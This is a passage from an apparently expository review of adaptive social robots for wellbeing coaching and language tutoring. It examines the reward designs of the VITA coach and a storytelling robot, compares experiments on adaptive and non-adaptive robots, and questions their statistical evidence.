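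The software measures facial valence and uses it in the reward, so smiles affect what the network learns over time. But those 11 numbers do not include the coachee's current facial valence, so the network chooses without it. Two coachees who talk for equally long, one smiling and one close to tears, can produce the same 11 numbers unless the rupture detector reacts to one of them.

The state also leaves out the words, so the network can't distinguish a ten-second answer about a friend recovering from surgery from a ten-second answer about a good lunch. The language model receives the whole conversation and could easily distinguish them, but if the network has chosen "new episode", the model will ask for another memory in both cases.

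One hand-written rule overrides all of this. A filter checks both the coachee's words and the model's reply for inappropriate content, including sexual content and self-harm. If the coachee's words trigger it, the robot says it found the answer very inappropriate, stops the session and calls a researcher. Calling a person is sensible, but the wording would be a bad response to someone who had just mentioned hurting themselves. The team reduced the risk by screening out volunteers with more than mild anxiety or depression and by having two researchers monitor from another room.

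### What the network learned from a human coach

An untrained network would make many bad choices with real coachees, so Spitale and colleagues first trained theirs on 5.5 hours of video calls between a human wellbeing coach and five coachees. The coachees were all researchers in the team's laboratory. The team labelled each of the coach's moves and calculated the reward that followed, which gave 748 examples. Three versions of Q-learning did about equally well on these examples, and the team chose the most widely used one.

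The paper describes the aim as emulating a human coach, but this training only partly does that. A program that imitated the coach would learn the coach's usual move in each situation, whereas Q-learning looks for the moves followed by the most reward. If the coach usually summarised after a long answer, but coachees talked and smiled more the few times the coach asked for a new memory instead, a program trained with Q-learning would learn to ask for a new memory.

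Each coachee's personal copy of the network started from this training, which used 748 examples. Four sessions of eight turns then added at most 32 choices per coachee. The copies could diverge from their common starting point, but 32 noisy observations are very little evidence about what suits one person.

### The reward in VITA

The formula is short:

R = FV + SD

FV is facial valence and SD is speech duration, each measured relative to a baseline.

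*Towards an Adaptive Robot for Sports and Rehabilitation Coaching* (2019) describes an earlier robot by Gordon and colleagues that taught a second language to children aged three to five and calculated its reward from their facial expressions. The children's valence rose, but this is close to what the program was trying to raise, and it does not show how much of the language they learned.

Spitale and colleagues included facial valence because it carries information about the coachee's emotional state. They included speech duration because the human coach in the recordings seemed to choose the next move based on how much the coachee had shared.

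The observation about the coach is a good reason to put speech duration in the state, but a weaker reason to put it in the reward. A coach who asks a follow-up question after a short answer uses its length to decide what to do, but may not want to make the next answer as long as possible. The human coach's own sessions did not score especially well on the formula. Their median reward was −3.09, so more than half of the turns scored below zero.

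Because the two terms are added together, a high value on one can also offset a low value on the other. A coachee who talks at length about something painful may score as well as one who gives a short, cheerful reply. The terms have equal weight, but whichever varies more from turn to turn will have more influence on what the program learns. The team attributed the later rise in reward at the company to coachees speaking for longer, which suggests that the robot was learning mainly from how long they spoke.

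The formula uses a baseline, so the robot doesn't score higher simply because someone is naturally cheerful. People who are getting something out of a gratitude exercise may well talk more and look happier, but the reward doesn't measure whether they did the exercise.

### A reward that was half learning

In *A Model-free Affective Reinforcement Learning Approach to Personalization*, Park, Grover and colleagues (2019) did include the purpose of the activity in the reward. Their robot, Tega, told stories from a library of 81 picture books to children aged four to six, most of whom were learning English as an additional language. Tega asked questions during each story, and the child then retold it. The robot learned a separate policy for each child over six to eight weekly sessions.

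The program had 20 possible states, which combined five ways the child could respond to a question (no answer, or a short or long answer given with or without a prompt) with four levels of how animated the child's face was. The four levels were based on the child's own range in the first session, because young children differ a lot in expressiveness. Each action was a sentence in the story, and there were six types, based on whether the sentence contained a word new to the child and whether its grammar was below, at or above the child's level. The robot couldn't assemble a story from separate sentences, so it used the estimates to choose a whole book. It explored heavily at first, but its exploration rate fell from 0.7 in the first session to 0.2 by the fifth.

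The reward for a sentence was

r = 0.5 × engagement + 0.5 × learning

Engagement ran from −100 to 100. Answering a question earned between 25 and 100, depending on how animated the child's face was, and not answering cost between 25 and 100. Learning depended on the retelling. If no phrase in it matched the robot's sentence, the score was −100. A matching phrase earned nothing if its words and grammar were both easy for the child, 50 if one of them was demanding, and 100 if both were. Some combinations show how the halves interact:

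| What the child does | Engagement | Learning | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with a very animated face and later reuses a new word in a demanding phrase | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Answers with a very animated face but reuses nothing from the sentence | 100 | −100 | 0 |
| Answers with a still face and later reuses a new word in a demanding phrase | 25 | 100 | 62.5 |
| Doesn't answer, has a still face, but later reuses a new word in a demanding phrase | −100 | 100 | 0 |

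The robot receives a fairly high reward when a child learns, even if the child is serious, and no reward when the child retains nothing, however delighted. VITA's formula instead gives a high reward when the person being coached is cheerful and talkative, regardless of what they say.

Park and colleagues rewarded the robot for both the children's learning and their engagement. Harder phrases earned a larger learning reward, so a program rewarded only for learning would tend to pick the most difficult book every time. The researchers added engagement to keep the difficulty at a level a child would stay with. The learning reward also restrains the robot from merely entertaining the children, although that was not the reason they gave for combining the two.

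The learning half also gave the robot a reason to keep introducing new words. The program kept a list of the words each child knew, starting with 1,000 common English words and adding each word the child used. Once a child had used a new word, it no longer counted as new, so the robot needed others to keep earning the full reward. A robot rewarded for smiles has no comparable reason to move a person on to something new, because a smile in the eighth session earns the same reward as one in the first.

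The learning score is still a proxy, since repeating a phrase a few minutes after hearing it isn't the same as knowing it months later. That is why the researchers also tested vocabulary at the end of the programme. But the score is much closer to the robot's purpose than a facial expression is. A wellbeing coach has no equally good measure, because self-acceptance doesn't appear in a transcript the way a new word does. The closest might be whether the coachee did what the exercise asked, such as naming a specific event and saying why it mattered, or writing the letter between sessions. Language models can now roughly judge this from transcripts.

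### Language models that choose directly

In several designs since 2025, the language model chooses the robot's actions as well as its words. The robot in *Introducing M* (2026) leads a five-day positive psychology programme in which the model writes the robot's lines and picks the facial expressions and gestures to go with them. Other software tracks the dialogue history, the phase of the conversation and progress through the task. Because the robot adapts to what the user says, it can take into account much that VITA's network cannot.

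Other systems also take non-verbal cues as input. In *Bridging Speech, Emotion, and Motion* (2026), a vision-language model, which accepts images as well as text, processes a person's words, face and posture together. Its instructions list the expressions and movements the robot can perform, and it must choose ones that match the sentence. Running such a model on continuous video takes a lot of computing power. In *Using Vision-Language Models as Proxies for Social Intelligence in Human-Robot Interaction*, Bu (2025) proposes a way to use less of it for a service robot in a café. The system sends video to the larger model only when simple detectors pick up a glance or an approach. The model then describes what is happening so that the robot can select an action.

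Pang, Kennington and Kawahara (2026), in *Closing the Affective Loop*, convert the cues to text first. Their listening robot scores each word the user says for emotional tone, using a dictionary of more than 20,000 words, and a neural network estimates emotion from the user's face. The software also scores the robot's own last sentence and gestures. A small language model, GPT-4.1-nano, receives the user's words and all the scores, and is instructed to act as an attentive listener and give emotional support in no more than 15 words. The model also selects an emotion for the robot's next response, which a separate program turns into movements.

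Five people talked to this robot for five minutes and to a version without the emotion scores for another five minutes. On average, they rated the full version 5.1 out of 7, compared with 4.75 for the other version, but they rated it slightly lower on whether it had understood them. With so few people, the difference could easily be due to chance.

The team also measured "distress recovery", which counts a person as recovering if their words are less negative in the turn after a negative one. People recovered every time with the full version and 72% of the time with the version without the scores. The 72% figure suggests that people often move on from a negative remark whatever the robot does, and changing the subject would count as recovery. Scoring words one at a time with a dictionary also works poorly for phrases like "not happy".

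None of these designs has a written reward formula, so the robot doesn't learn from session to session to produce more smiles. Its behaviour depends on the designer's instructions and on how the model's developer trained it. For most chat models, that training included people's ratings of replies. A designer can rewrite the instructions but usually can't inspect the training. VITA's formula may be a poor measure of good coaching, but anyone can read it and see what it omits.

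### Whether the robot's move caused the reaction

Any program that learns from people's reactions has to distinguish the ones its own actions caused from the rest. A coachee who arrives in a good mood will talk and smile more whatever the robot does, and the program may attribute this to the robot's last question.

Spitale, Babu and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Causality for HRI*, looked for causes in the recordings of VITA's 17 workplace coachees. One analysis compared whole sessions using structural equation modelling, in which researchers propose relationships among several measures and test how well they fit the data. Coachees who spoke more loudly tended to think better of the robot. Those who tightened their eyelids more, a movement the researchers associate with tension, tended to think worse of it and feel less of a working alliance with it. The paper's tables list only one link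 with the coachees' own mood, a very weak one with chin raising. A good fit doesn't establish the direction of influence. Liking the robot could make people speak more loudly, or speaking more loudly could get them better replies from it.

The other analysis compared single turns, using an algorithm that searches for causal links and allows for unmeasured causes. The team ran it on 30 random subsets of the data and kept the links found in most of them. None of these links had a clear direction. The researchers suspect unmeasured causes, such as the coachee's mood that day or cultural norms about expression. Speech duration was linked to the reward, but this was expected because the reward includes speech duration.

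Hidden causes are a particular problem in the initial training on the human coach. The coach chose moves based on what people said, but the network's state doesn't include their words. The coach may have tended to summarise when somebody had little left to say. If so, the recordings would show short answers after summaries, and the program would treat summarising as a cause of people talking less. More recordings of the same kind would only reinforce the mistake. Having a robot choose its moves at random for some sessions would separate the effect of a summary from the coach's reasons for giving one, though some questions would be badly timed.

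## Experiments that compare adaptive and non-adaptive robots

The most direct way to find out whether adaptation helps is to test two versions of a robot, differing only in whether they adapt, on similar groups of people. Researchers have done this mainly with robots that teach, because a vocabulary test is quicker and less ambiguous than a measure of wellbeing. Most of these experiments date from before 2025, and their results are mixed, partly because some measured how much participants liked the robot, some how much attention participants paid to it, and others what participants learned.

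### What the other robot does

A finding that an adaptive robot works better means little unless we know what it was compared with. Spitale and colleagues built three versions of the Cambridge coach. The scripted version spoke the same lines whatever the coachee said. The generic version used a language model to respond to the coachee's words and chose its moves with the network trained on the human coach. The adaptive version worked the same way, but its network kept learning from each coachee.

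Before taking a robot to the company, the team ran a pilot with four people from their own university department. Each did four exercises with the scripted robot and the same four with either the adaptive or the generic version, for a total of 32 sessions. The participants had the most negative attitude towards the scripted robot and felt more tense with it. The reward tended to rise over the four sessions with the adaptive version and followed no clear trend with the generic one. The team chose the adaptive version for the company.

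The pilot cannot show that the adaptive coach was better than the generic one. No participant tried both, so any difference between the coaches might only reflect differences between people, and with four participants the team rightly ran no statistical tests. Participants' low opinion of the scripted version isn't evidence for adaptation either, because both other versions used a language model that responded to what people said, and that could explain the whole preference.

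The rising reward looks more promising, because the reward didn't rise with the generic version. But the reward counted talking and positive expressions, and people may talk more to any robot as they get used to it. The office workers who had a scripted coach, which didn't adapt to them, for four weeks spoke for more than twice as long in the last session as in the first.

### Adapting what the robot teaches

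The best evidence for adaptation comes from a storytelling robot that Park and colleagues tested in three Boston-area schools. They divided 67 children into three groups, balanced for age, gender, school and language skills. In one group, the robot used its learned policy to choose stories for each child. In another, the same robot followed a fixed curriculum. The third group took the tests but never met the robot. The robot used children's names and chatted at the start and end in the same way in both of its groups, so only the stories differed.

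The team put 25 unfamiliar words into four of the books, for example by replacing "noise" with "clamor". Every child with a robot heard those four books, and the policy or the curriculum determined only the difficulty of the version they heard. In the test, children picked the matching picture out of four for each word, so a child who guessed every time would get about 75% wrong.

| Group | Wrong answers before | Wrong answers after |
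|---|---|---|
| No robot | 79% | 75% |
| Robot with a fixed curriculum | 75% | 61% |
| Robot that chose stories for each child | 74% | 51% |

Allowing for lucky guesses, children learned roughly eight words with the personalised robot and five with the fixed one. Such gaps are often expressed as Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. The gap between the two robots was 0.69. The gap between the fixed robot and no robot was 1.18, which is unsurprising because children without a robot did not hear the stories.

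Choosing books better produced a decent gain of three words out of 25. Park and colleagues also compare their results with an earlier experiment by Collins, in which a person read stories to children learning English. Those children got 53% of the words wrong if the reader explained them and 68% wrong otherwise, so the personalised robot did about as well as the reader who explained the words. Park and colleagues also mention a gain in grammar in their abstract, but their results section has figures only for vocabulary.

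The personalised group also looked more engaged. Wrist sensors recorded stronger electrodermal activity (changes in sweating that tend to accompany arousal), and the children leaned towards the robot more often. Both measures are ambiguous, however. The sensor readings were already higher during the opening chat, when both robots behaved the same way, perhaps because the children in this group were looking forward to a better story or because they sweated more in general. They also leaned back more often, which could mean that they were fidgeting.

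It is hard to tell how much the program adapted to each child. It had to learn about 120 combinations of state and action, and on average it tried each one fewer than four times per child. The team argues that the policies became individual because any two children's policies agreed on the best action only 21% of the time. But with six actions to choose from, two random policies would agree about 17% of the time, so the low agreement could reflect real differences between children or just noise. The robot may have helped partly because its reward favoured new words and demanding grammar, which might have suited most of these children. Researchers could test whether the personalisation mattered by giving some children the stories that the program had chosen for another child.

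A British experiment is often cited alongside this one, but its evidence is much weaker. *Robot education peers in a situated primary school study* (Baxter, Ashurst and colleagues, 2017) describes two classes of seven- and eight-year-olds, 59 children in all, that each had a small humanoid robot in the classroom for two weeks. With no researcher in the room, children took turns to spend five minutes with the robot, sorting pictures on a touchscreen. Some pictures were about the Stone Age, which was new to them, and others were about times tables, which they already studied.

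One class had a robot that returned the child's gaze, used the child's name and spoke in a friendly way. It also matched the speed and accuracy of its own moves to the child's, and repeated a set of pictures if the child had done badly on it. The other class had a robot that did none of this.

On the Stone Age test, the class with the personalised robot improved from 73% to 81%, and the other class from 76% to 80%. The test had 24 pictures, so the classes finished about a sixth of a picture apart. Baxter and colleagues base their favourable conclusion on a different measure, called normalised gain:

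(score after − score before) / (maximum score − score before)

Normalised gain is meant to be fair to children who start with a high score and have little room to improve. A child who goes from 12 correct answers to 18 has gained six out of a possible 12, and scores 0.5. But a child who drops from 23 to 20 has lost three when only one was available to gain, and scores −3. A few strong pupils who do worse on the second test can therefore greatly lower the average for a whole class. Something like this probably happened in the class with the ordinary robot, which had an average normalised gain of −0.38 even though its average score went up. The other class averaged 0.25.

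The spelling scores are another reason for doubt. The robots did not teach spelling, but the researchers collected the weekly scores to see whether any benefit had carried over. Scores rose from 62% to 80% in the class with the personalised robot and fell from 65% to 53% in the other. Baxter and colleagues tentatively treat this as evidence for the personalised robot. A simpler explanation is that the classes had different teachers and differed in other ways during the fortnight, which could also have affected the Stone Age scores. With only one class per robot, the experiment can't separate the robot's effect from other differences between the classes.

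Results for times tables did not differ between the two robots, and the children gave both similar ratings for enjoyment, social presence and support. Even a clear difference would not have shown whether the names, the gaze or the extra practice had caused it.

### Adapting remarks and hints

Other experiments kept the material the same and adapted what the robot said about it. Gao and colleagues gave 12 adults the puzzle tutor that learned which supportive remarks each person liked, and gave another 12 a tutor that picked remarks at random. Both robots used the same rules to decide when someone seemed to need help, so the experiment compared a robot that adapts and personalises with one that only adapts.

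Everyone solved three puzzles alone before meeting the robot and three more afterwards. People who had the personalised robot became 129 seconds faster on average, and those who had the random robot became 154 seconds faster. Individual improvements varied by about 90 seconds either side of these averages, and the difference between the groups was not statistically significant. Gao and colleagues still conclude that people solve puzzles more efficiently with the random robot, but their figures do not establish this.

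They also conclude that people preferred it, but they measured preference in an odd way. Participants rated how much they liked each of the four kinds of remark, and the researchers converted the ratings into ideal shares and checked how closely the robot's choices matched them. If someone rates the four kinds 5, 4, 4 and 3 out of 5, the ideal shares are 33%, 25%, 25% and 17%. A robot choosing at random uses each kind 25% of the time, which is very close to those shares. A robot that has correctly identified the favourite and uses it 70% of the time is much further away. A robot therefore scores worse on this measure for settling on a favourite, even the right one.

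On more direct questions, the two groups gave similar ratings for engagement, help and two other qualities. The random robot did better on one individual question about engagement, but the questionnaire seems to have had 11 questions, and with that many separate tests at least one difference is quite likely to appear by chance. So this experiment gives no sign that personalised remarks helped, and only a hint that they did harm.

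A much larger German experiment, reported in *How adaptive social robots influence cognitive, emotional, and self-regulated learning* (Ackermann, Lange and colleagues, 2025), had 120 adults learn some Swahili by placing objects around a room. A humanoid robot told them in Swahili where each object belonged, and then in German whether they had put it in the right place. After a mistake, it might add a hint, such as a suggestion to break the sentence into smaller parts. The hints never revealed the answer.

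Thirty people got no hints, and 30 got one after every mistake. For another 30, the robot adjusted the rate of hints every five minutes, giving fewer to people who had placed at least half of their objects correctly and more to people who said they were not enjoying themselves. For the last 30, the robot adjusted the rate in the same way and also tailored each hint to the mistake, for example by pointing out that the learner had already met the last word.

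| The robot's hints | Hints per five minutes | Enjoyment (1 to 5) | Correct placements | Words remembered (of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 3.3 | 35% | 2.4 |
| After every mistake | 3.5 | 3.8 | 33% | 2.5 |
| Adaptive rate | 2.4 | 3.3 | 34% | 2.3 |
| Adaptive rate, tailored to the mistake | 1.7 | 3.2 | 37% | 3.0 |

The adaptive rate made no significant difference to performance or to the vocabulary test. People enjoyed it less than getting a hint after every mistake, and this difference was significant. Ackermann and colleagues suspect that the robot's changing behaviour put people off. That may be right, but people may just have liked getting hints. The adaptive robot gave fewer in total, and none for the first five minutes because it had nothing to adapt to yet.

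People who received the tailored hints remembered an average of 3.0 words, compared with 2.3 for people who received general hints at an adaptive rate, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. People given tailored hints also did more of some kinds of reflection on their own progress, which was associated with better learning.

The team later examined the same experiment attempt by attempt in *Real-time cognitive-affective dynamics of failure feedback in a technology-based learning task* (Ackermann, Lange and colleagues, 2026). This analysis covered 90 of the original learners, leaving out the 30 who got no hints. People were more likely to get their next placement right after a hint than after a mistake with no hint, and adapting the rate did not change this benefit. Unexpectedly, hints about how to work out the sentence helped less on the very next attempt if the robot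 had tailored them, although people with tailored hints did better overall in the statistical model.

The researchers suggest that tailored hints were longer and took more effort to absorb, which slowed people down at first and helped them later. This is a reasonable idea, but the overall advantage is small. The success rate after a mistake was 31% with tailored hints and 27% in each of the other groups, and the difference is not significant in a simple comparison of the groups.

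Unexpectedly, hints about the sentence helped people more when they had reported boredom at the start of a period. So it would have been a mistake for a robot to treat these learners' boredom as a sign that its hints weren't working and give fewer of them.

In *Social Robots in Applied Settings* (Donnermann and colleagues, 2022), a robot tutored university students over three sessions. Students who took part got better exam grades than those who did not. However, grades, motivation and ratings of the tutor were no higher with the adaptive version than with the non-adaptive one, even though students noticed that the robot was adapting to them. Spitale and colleagues describe earlier work in which an adaptive system performed better but users did not notice the adaptation. Whether people notice adaptation therefore seems a poor guide to whether it helps them.

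### When people like one robot and do better with another

In the studies so far, how much users liked the robot and how much they learned mostly did not rise and fall together, but the two did not clearly conflict. A few experiments suggest that they can conflict.

In *Exploring task and social engagement in companion social robots*, Ravandi, Khan and colleagues (2025) had 58 engineering students play a memory game next to a robot with an animated face. After every eight rounds, the robot told some students their score and commented on their progress. With others it talked about feelings, saying it hoped they were still happy playing and asking how they felt about their results. A third group heard a mixture. The comments followed a script, so the study tested the effect of what a robot talks about, not of adaptation.

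Before the first comment, students in the score group and the feelings group were equally accurate, at 68%. In the next two blocks, the score group averaged 77% and the feelings group 63%. The mixed group, at 74%, did not differ significantly from either. The feelings group may have done worse because talk about feelings distracted them, or because they weren't told their scores.

The researchers also report that talk about feelings raised social engagement, because students who heard it made more eye contact with the robot than the score group did. The published averages don't really support this. In the first block, before any of the comments, the students who would later hear about feelings already looked at the robot in about 2.9 rounds out of eight, against 1.0 for the score group. In the later blocks, the figures fell to about 1.8 and 0.6, so the gap narrowed after the comments began.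 The group that made more eye contact was not the group that did better. Students also looked at the robot more often in rounds they lost (26%) than in rounds they won (16%), so some of the eye contact may have been a reaction to failure.

*A systematic review on robot-assisted language learning for adults* covers an experiment by de Haas and Conijn in which robots rewarded learners, punished them or gave no feedback. Learners learned most from punishing feedback, but they liked it less and it motivated them less. A robot that chose its feedback by how much people liked it would have moved away from the kind that taught them most. This doesn't show that punishment is a good policy for a coach, because a short experiment would not detect people who later quit.

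Kennedy, Baxter and Belpaeme, three of the researchers behind the classroom experiment with the Stone Age pictures, warned in 2015 that a robot tutor's social behaviour can harm children's learning. Gao and colleagues describe the concern as distraction, since a child who is busy interacting with the robot may pay less attention to the task. They also cite research on praise, which children may enjoy even when it undermines their motivation to learn.

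Many favourable results for adaptive robots are about liking, engagement or trust. Axelsson and Skantze tested a robot that adapted its presentations to the listener, and their 43 participants preferred the adaptive version. *A Multimodal Adaptive Framework for Social Interaction with the MiRo-E Robot* summarises earlier work, including an empathic tutor that improved students' engagement and a robot teammate that people trusted most when it aligned itself with their preferences. These results are worthwhile, especially for a robot that people have to keep using, but they don't show whether people learn more or feel better.

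### What might separate the successes from the failures

Adapting what a robot teaches seems more likely to help than adapting how it teaches. Park and colleagues adapted which stories a child heard, and the children learned more words. Gao and colleagues adapted the type of encouragement and found no benefit. In the Swahili experiment, changing how often people got hints did not improve learning, while changing what the hints were about may have helped a little. Teaching software without a robot fits this pattern. According to Ackermann and colleagues, it can produce moderate to strong gains, usually by adapting to what learners know and how they perform.

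There is also a plausible mechanism. A child who already knows every word in a story can't learn a new word from it, however engaged the child is. Encouragement doesn't limit learning in this way, since most people can probably learn to solve a puzzle whether the robot says it is hard or tells them not to worry.

The choice of reward may also matter, since half of the storytelling robot's reward depended on learning. Gao and colleagues suggest that a personalised tutor may need a stronger focus on performance. But their reward included progress on the puzzle as well as thanks, so the contrast with the storytelling robot is not clear-cut. The Swahili robot had no reward and followed a fixed table based on its designers' assumption that unhappy learners need more hints.

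Gao and colleagues favour loss of variety as the explanation, since a robot that settles on one kind of remark becomes predictable. The Swahili experiment seems to conflict with this, because participants enjoyed the most consistent robot most. Perhaps people like variety in what a robot says but want to know whether it will help them when they get something wrong. A robot could also explain why it changes its behaviour. Ackermann and colleagues cite work by Schodde and colleagues in which a language tutor that adapted to learners and explained each change improved both engagement and learning.

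The robots also had very different amounts of information. The storytelling program learned from about 420 sentences per child, spread over six to eight weeks, while the puzzle tutor had only three puzzles. The Swahili robot could update its rate of hints at most five times in half an hour, and Ackermann and colleagues admit that this may have been too slow to catch changes in how people were doing. A robot that needs weeks to learn about someone will seem ineffective after an afternoon, so some of the failures may be due more to the length of the experiment than to adaptation.

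These explanations are hard to separate because the experiments differ in many ways at once. The clearest success involved young children, stories, several weeks and a reward for learning, whereas the clearest failures involved adults, a single session and a puzzle or a placement game.

Small samples make the problem worse. With 12 people in each group, an experiment has an 80% chance of detecting a real difference only if Cohen's d is at least about 1.2, which is larger than the difference between having a storytelling robot and having none. With 30 in each group, d must still be about 0.74. Adaptation adjusts a robot that may already be quite good, so its effect is probably smaller than that. Ackermann and colleagues cite reviews that put the average effect of giving any feedback between 0.38 and 0.73, with feedback making performance worse in a fair share of cases. To have the same chance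 of detecting an effect of 0.3, researchers would need about 175 people per group. The experiments that found no difference therefore do not rule out a modest benefit. The positive results also call for some caution, because small experiments that reach significance tend to overstate the effect.

*Meta-Analyzing the Impacts of Social Robots on Children's Social and Emotional Development* (2026) combines many studies and groups them by the role the robot played. Robots in what it calls adaptive roles had the largest average effect, with a Hedges' g (nearly the same as Cohen's d) of 1.05, compared with 0.44 for robots that acted as tutors. But the figure for adaptive roles comes from three studies and the one for tutors from 62, and the researchers urge caution. Because the ranking compares different studies, the adaptive robots may also have done well because of the children they worked with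 or the skills they taught. Only an experiment that includes a non-adaptive version of the same robot can rule that out.

### Wellbeing, and adapting to non-verbal cues

Teaching experiments are an imperfect guide to coaching. If robots teach better because they adapt to what people know, a wellbeing coach may be unable to use the same method, because it has no right answers to check users' responses against.

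Few of these experiments tested adaptation to non-verbal cues. The puzzle tutor listened for thanks, the Swahili robot asked people to rate their enjoyment on a touchscreen, and the robot in the memory game followed a script. The personalised classroom robot returned children's gaze, but it also did half a dozen other things that the ordinary robot did not.

The storytelling robot comes closer, since its program used children's faces along with their answers and retellings, but Park and colleagues did not test a version that ignored their faces. Children's faces were more animated just before questions they then answered, so their expressions gave some information about engagement. The link was weak, though, even in the personalised group, where it was strongest. The robot might have chosen much the same books from the answers and retellings alone.

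The chatbot experiment by Schmidmaier and colleagues used a placebo group, which isolated the cue far better, and found no significant gain in perceived empathy. But it tested a single conversation and did not follow people over the weeks in which their wellbeing might change.

Comparisons between wellbeing coaches are even rarer. Apart from the pilot with four people, Spitale and colleagues cite one by Churamani and colleagues, who tested static, adaptive and continually personalised versions of a robotic coach. Users tended to prefer the personalised version. This is encouraging if the aim is for people to enjoy the sessions, but preferences can differ widely from results, as they did for the language learners who disliked being punished.

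## What deployments lasting weeks have found

Wellbeing changes over weeks, so studying a robot's effect on it requires people to use the robot for weeks. A few teams have done this in an office, in student bedrooms and at a community centre, and wellbeing scores rose in most of these studies. However, most of the studies only compared people's scores with their scores before they met the robot, so the robot may not have caused the rise.

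### Four weeks at a technology company

Spitale and colleagues tested the adaptive version of the Cambridge coach at Cambridge Consultants, the company where they had earlier tested scripted robots. They screened 25 employees and excluded eight who reported more than mild anxiety or depression. The other 17 were aged 18 to 55, knew little about robots and were unpaid. Each had one ten-minute session a week for four weeks, or about 40 minutes of coaching in total. The exercises dealt with savouring a good memory, gratitude, accomplishments, and opportunities that arise when others are lost.

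The employees filled in Ryff's Psychological Well-being Scale a week before the study and again at the end. Four of the six sub-scales rose significantly:

| Sub-scale | Median before | Median after |
|---|---|---|
| Personal growth | 5 | 13 |
| Positive relations with others | 8 | 17 |
| Purpose in life | 7 | 14 |
| Self-acceptance | 8 | 13 |

Chance probably doesn't explain these rises, because the test statistics imply that hardly anyone's score for personal growth fell. But the size of the rises is puzzling. The paper doesn't give the number of questions in each sub-scale or explain the scoring. The lowest answer to a question on Ryff's scale normally counts as 1, so a sub-scale with a median of 5 could have had at most five questions. If it had three, as in a common short version, the typical employee's average answer rose from 1.7, near the bottom of the scale, to 4.3.

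That would be a strangely low starting score for people who had passed a mental health screening, and a remarkable change after 40 minutes of coaching. A difference in scoring between the two occasions could also produce such a jump, although the paper contains no evidence of one. In the abstract of the 2025 journal version, Spitale and colleagues again claim significant improvement in the same 17 people.

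The interviews were mostly favourable. One man who had arrived at a session in a bad mood said it helped. Another said he would be more sincere with the robot about a bad day than with a colleague. Several felt the robot had listened to them, but one woman did not feel "understood as a person", and another participant found "no real empathy" in its replies.

### Why scores can rise without the robot's help

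The study had no comparison group, so it can't separate the robot's effect from everything else that happened that month. Some people volunteer for a wellbeing programme during a bad spell, and bad spells tend to pass. A stressful project may have ended. The employees also answered the same questionnaires repeatedly and may have guessed that the researchers hoped scores would rise. The robot itself asked them to fill in the forms at the end of each session, and someone who has just spent ten minutes recalling good things may briefly rate their life more highly.

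A comparison group would go through most of the same things, so researchers could subtract its change:

effect = rise with the robot − rise in the comparison group

If scores rise by five points with the robot and by three without it, the robot's effect is two points. What those two points mean depends on the comparison group. A comparison with employees on a waiting list would show whether the programme as a whole helped, while one with employees who did the same exercises on paper would show what the robot added. To test adaptation, the team would have needed a group using the generic coach from their pilot, which did not keep learning from each person.

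### The reward that rose in week four

The mean reward was −2.80 in the second week, −3.16 in the third and −0.06 in the fourth. Spitale and colleagues conclude that the program learned to adapt to each person. They say the first week doesn't fit the trend because the program was still exploring. But the reward didn't rise steadily after that either, since it fell in the third week before rising sharply in the fourth.

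The statistical evidence for the jump is weaker than the paper suggests. The team compared week four with weeks two and three, and reported t values of 2.42 and 2.47. To allow for multiple comparisons, they set the significance threshold at a p-value below 0.0125 instead of the usual 0.05. With 17 people, those t values give p-values of about 0.03 in an ordinary two-sided test, so neither comparison meets the threshold.

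Even if the rise is real, it may not be due to the coach's adaptation. The team attributes it to coachees speaking for longer, but office workers with a scripted coach, which could not learn, also came to speak for longer. In the analysis by Spitale and colleagues, their median speaking time rose by 22% between the second and fourth weeks. The equivalent figure for the adaptive coach was 32%. The increases are roughly similar, though the studies may not have measured speech in quite the same way.

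The exercise also changed every week, and the paper doesn't mention varying the order. If everyone did the exercise about closed and open doors last, that exercise might have caused the jump in week four. A story about a disappointment that turned out well probably takes longer to tell than a list of things to be grateful for.

Another possibility is that it was the coachees who learned. After four weeks, they gave an average rating of 4.1 out of 5 to the statement that the robot's speech was adapting to what they said, but also 3.8 to the statement that they were adapting to what the robot said. One woman said she had "adjusted the way [she] spoke".

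The scripted study supports this explanation. The robot's mistakes, such as interrupting, took up a median of 16% of the first session and 6% of the fourth, even though the robot could not improve. Its coachees had presumably worked out how to talk to it, perhaps by avoiding pauses that it would mistake for the end of an answer. If the adaptive robot's coachees did the same, their answers would have become longer and its reward would have risen even if it had learned nothing useful.

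The team could have checked some of this by reporting which moves the robot came to choose more often, and whether those were the moves that drew longer answers. Without that, the rising reward shows at most that the robot got more of what its reward measured. By week four the robot scored higher than the professional human coach whose sessions supplied the training data, who averaged −2.72 on the same formula, but few people would conclude from this that the robot had become the better coach.

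The paper also doesn't report whether the people whose rewards rose most had the largest gains in wellbeing. That would be a more relevant test of the reward, but 17 people are too few to do it well, because the correlation would have to be about 0.48 or higher to reach significance.

### Ruptures that the detector missed

The detector logged no interaction ruptures in the four weeks, but some coachees complained in interviews that the robot interrupted them or took too long to reply. The delays came partly from OpenAI's servers and partly from the filter for inappropriate content.

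The team then watched five randomly chosen clips and found an average of about three ruptures per session, each lasting around three seconds. The scripted coach had caused 15 to 20 per session, each lasting about ten seconds, so conversation with the newer robot seems to have been much smoother. But if the five clips were typical, the 68 planned sessions would have contained about 200 ruptures, and even with 53% recall the detector should have found roughly 100. It had apparently stopped working in the new setting, perhaps because such short ruptures filled only a small part of each ten-second window.

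The program that chose the robot's next move received "no rupture" at every turn, so the only cues from the coachee that could influence its choice were how long they had spoken and how long they had been silent. This limits what the study can show about non-verbal cues.

### The contrast with the scripted coach

Spitale's earlier, scripted workplace study is roughly comparable, because it lasted just as long and used three of the same four exercises. According to the later paper, the earlier study's coachees did not improve significantly in wellbeing. The earlier study had more people (26 against 17), so a small sample doesn't explain the contrast, and a doubling of their scores would have been hard to miss.

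So something probably did differ between the studies, but adaptation to non-verbal cues is only one possible explanation. The newer robot also used a language model, so it could respond to what people told it. The two groups may have differed too, and the team had replaced the exercise that the first group found hardest. Coachees' ratings suggest that the language model mattered more. They gave the robot 4.1 out of 5 for adapting its speech to what they said, and 3.3 for adapting its behaviour to what they did.

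The averages in the scripted study also hide cases that went badly. One coachee stopped answering the robot in the third and fourth weeks. Another became more reluctant to share after the robot interrupted, and stayed that way until the end. A third was guarded in the first week and then opened up. A robot that personalises its coaching should be most useful to people like these, but there were very few of them, and the adaptive study does not report results by person.

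### Two weeks in students' rooms

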